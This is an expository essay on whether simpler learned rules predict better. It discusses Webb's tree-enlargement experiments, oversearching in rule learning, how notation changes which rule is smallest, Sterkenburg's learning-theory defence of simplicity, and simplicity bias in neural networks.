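Webb tested the Occam thesis by making trees larger without changing their answers on the training data. This is possible because each leaf labels a whole region of inputs, parts of which may contain no training examples.

Suppose ten examples have two measurements, A and B. The three examples with A ≤ 5 are positive and the other seven are negative, so the tree-building program C4.5 splits at A = 5 and stops. All five examples with B > 5 are negative and have A > 5. The tree labels any input with A ≤ 5 and B > 5 as positive, although no training example falls in that region. Webb scores the evidence for a label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of those with that label. The three examples with A ≤ 5 give a score of 0.80 for positive, and the five with B > 5 give 0.86 for negative. Webb's program,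 C4.5X, therefore adds a test of B below the positive leaf and labels the empty region negative.

Webb tested this on 13 public data sets, splitting each at random into 80 per cent training and 20 per cent test data, 100 times. C4.5 produces a full tree and a *pruned* one, with poorly supported branches removed, which gave 26 comparisons. The additions made most trees about 50 per cent larger. They raised average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets for both kinds of tree. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in 15 of the 26 comparisons and fell by one in two. Both of those losses were on the same thyroid data set, where accuracy fell from 99.51 to 99.46 per cent.

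The gains in accuracy were small. The largest, for full trees on a heart disease data set, was from 72.8 to 74.4 per cent. The tests also overestimate the significance of the gains, because the 100 splits of each data set reuse the same examples. But the larger trees were better on almost every data set, whereas the Occam thesis predicts that they will usually be worse.

Webb's tables also show that making trees smaller can help. Pruning raised C4.5's accuracy on nine data sets, lowered it on one, and left it unchanged to one decimal place on the other three. On diabetes data, pruning cut the average tree from 165 nodes to 112 and raised its accuracy from 70.2 to 72.2 per cent. Webb's program then added 52 nodes and raised accuracy by another 0.6 points. Accuracy depended on which tests the tree contained, and the number of tests predicted it poorly. Webb says that the results give no reason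 to prefer complexity for its own sake.

### Searching too much

An exact solver considers every rule up to the minimum size, at least implicitly. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that searching more widely for rules made predictions less accurate on many real data sets. They argue that any sample contains "fluke" rules, which fit it well but predict badly, and that a longer search is more likely to find one.

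Many terms can fit the data by chance. On 100 variables there are 1,293,600 terms with three literals. Suppose the labels are coin flips and each term is true on ten examples. Then about 1,260 of the terms are true only on examples with label 1, though none of them helps predict the label of a new example. A greedy search that adds one literal at a time tests only 594 terms in choosing three literals.

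Penalizing length protects against such flukes. At eight bits per literal, each of these terms takes 24 bits and accounts for only ten labels, so the Occam bound provides no support for it. Programs that judge a rule by its fit alone are most at risk.

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, pointed out that the 1995 study used only one scoring formula and approximated exhaustive search. They tried nine formulas with exhaustive search on 22 data sets. More search improved predictions with two simple formulas, precision (the share of the examples a rule covers that have the right label) and the odds ratio, but worsened them with more complex formulas. Average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in the two cases they plot as examples of steady improvement and steady decline.

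More search also produced fewer but longer rules. With precision as the score, Janssen and Fürnkranz report an average of 20.4 rules instead of 27.7, with 3.3 conditions per rule instead of 2.6. When the program could use only one rule per class, exhaustive search improved the results for every scoring formula except one that they had learned from other data. With precision as the score, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 68.6 per cent. Optimal trees similarly beat greedy trees when both had the same depth limit.

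In the talk abstract *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos generalizes from the effect of search and proposes estimating a rule's error from the steps of the search that found it. The same rule can then have different expected errors, depending on how a program reached it. The rule's true error is fixed, but a long search changes how strongly a good fit counts as evidence that the error is low. Two versions of this method made a rule learner significantly more accurate.

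In 1999 Domingos argued that people confuse two versions of Occam's razor. One prefers simple rules for their own sake, which is reasonable because people understand them more easily. The other prefers simple rules because they are expected to predict more accurately. Domingos rejected this second version both as a universal principle and as a practical rule of thumb. To avoid fitting noise, he recommended using knowledge of the subject to limit which rules a program may consider.

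### Two notations, two smallest rules

The smallest rule depends on the notation, which is a further difficulty for the Occam thesis. The *parity* of n variables, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, is short in a notation that has XOR: x1 XOR x2 XOR … XOR xn. As a DNF it needs 2^(n−1) terms. Every term must mention all n variables, because a term that left one out would be true on two inputs that differ only in that variable, and these have opposite parities. Each term is therefore true on only one input, and 2^(n−1) inputs have an odd number of 1s. That is 16 terms for n = 5 and 524,288 for n = 20. A decision tree for the parity of five variables needs 31 tests.

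This can change the predictions. Suppose a sample on five variables consists of 00000 with label 0 and the five inputs with exactly one 1, all with label 1. The table compares two rules that fit this sample, using both DNF and a notation that combines ANDs of unnegated variables with XOR.

| Rule | Terms as a DNF | Terms as an XOR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 OR x3 OR x4 OR x5 | 5 | 31 |
| x1 XOR x2 XOR x3 XOR x4 XOR x5 | 16 | 5 |

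The OR is the smallest DNF that fits the sample, and the parity is the smallest XOR of ANDs. They disagree on 15 of the 26 unseen inputs, such as 11000, where the OR outputs 1 and the parity outputs 0. A learner that always takes the smallest rule will make opposite predictions on those 15 inputs depending on which notation it uses, and the sample contains no evidence about which notation is right.

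Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function, reduces this dependence because changing the programming language alters that length by at most a constant. But the constant can be larger than the description of a small rule, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function.

### The case for small classes of rules

The strongest reply on behalf of simplicity concerns classes of rules, not single rules. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, measures a class by its VC dimension, which does not depend on how the rules are written. A class with a lower VC dimension gives better guarantees for the same amount of data, so a learner should express what it already believes about the target as the simplest class it can. The guarantees mean only that the learner will probably find nearly the best rule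 in that class, and even the best rule may be poor.

With five variables, the two notations above allow 32 ORs of unnegated variables and 32 parities, counting the empty ones. Both classes have VC dimension 5, and 162 random examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, provided that the class contains the target. The theory gives no reason to prefer either class, so the choice has to come from knowledge of the subject.

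A small class has another advantage, which Sterkenburg calls "what you see is what you get". The error on the sample is probably close to the true error for all rules in the class at once, so if none of them is accurate, their errors on the sample will probably be high. For example, if the target is the parity of all five variables and the inputs are uniform, every OR is wrong on at least 47 per cent of them, so no OR will come close to fitting a large sample. If the class contains every possible function, one of them always fits the sample, so a perfect fit is no evidence of accuracy on unseen inputs.

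In a sequel under the same title, Sterkenburg (2026) defends *regularization*, which means accepting a worse fit in return for a simpler rule. Suppose that a learner considers a list of M rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every rule on m random examples differs from its true error by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2m) ).

With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on how far true error can exceed sample error is 12 percentage points for rules of up to 200 bits. A 200-bit rule that mislabels 10 per cent of the sample therefore has a true error of at most 22 per cent. For a 2,000-bit rule that fits the sample perfectly, the limit is 27.8 per cent. The shorter rule has the better guarantee, although it makes 500 mistakes on the sample.

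Sterkenburg argues that this justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. That seems right when the goal is a guaranteed limit on the error. But it does not establish the Occam thesis, because a rule with a smaller upper bound on its error can still have a larger error, and Webb's larger trees were more accurate than the smaller trees he built them from.

### Simple functions in neural networks

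Training a large neural network, such as a language model, changes its numerical weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples, without searching for a short description. These networks often have enough weights to memorise their data, and Sterkenburg notes that the standard theory seems unable to explain why they predict well.

One possible explanation is that networks favour simple functions anyway, meaning those with low Kolmogorov complexity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe work by Mingard and colleagues on networks that learn Boolean functions. Few functions have short descriptions, so a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit its sample would almost always pick a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's preference for a function falls exponentially as its complexity grows, which is a milder bias than always choosing the smallest function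 but offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions.

The networks learned simple Boolean functions well but did badly on complex ones, which are the great majority. Over all functions, they did no better than chance on average, as Schaffer's theorem implies. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that the networks' preference for simple functions helps because the data people care about are simple, and that it is an open question why those data are simple.

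Parity is a reason for caution about explaining neural networks' success by a preference for simple functions. A short program computes parity, but a learner that relies on averages over the examples sees no progress until it has found all the relevant variables. Training in small steps relies mostly on such averages, so a function with a short description can still be hard for a network to learn. Results on Boolean functions also do not show that the same preference explains the success of language models.

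### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Webb accepts that people have good practical reasons to prefer simple rules, which are easier to understand, communicate and use. These reasons hold even when a larger rule is slightly more accurate.

Small rules are clearly easier to check. If a rule reads five variables, an expert can go through all 32 combinations of values and compare each output with what is known about the subject. A rule that reads 20 variables has more than a million combinations. Small rules can also require fewer measurements. If each variable is a medical test, a conjunction of five literals needs at most five tests per patient, while the rule that the elimination algorithm finds for the same target might need hundreds.

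Readers do not always prefer short rules, however. In 2020 Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers on how plausible they found various rules. They found no strong preference for simple rules, and on some topics a weak preference for longer ones. They relate this to known biases such as the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed statement more probable than a less detailed one that it implies. A longer rule may convince more people because it lists more conditions, even though it takes more work to check.

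The best measure of size depends on which of these reasons applies. If people will check the rule by hand, the number of variables or leaves matters most. If the aim is to reduce cost, what matters is the total price of the tests that a typical case needs, so a tree with three cheap tests may be better than a tree with one expensive test.
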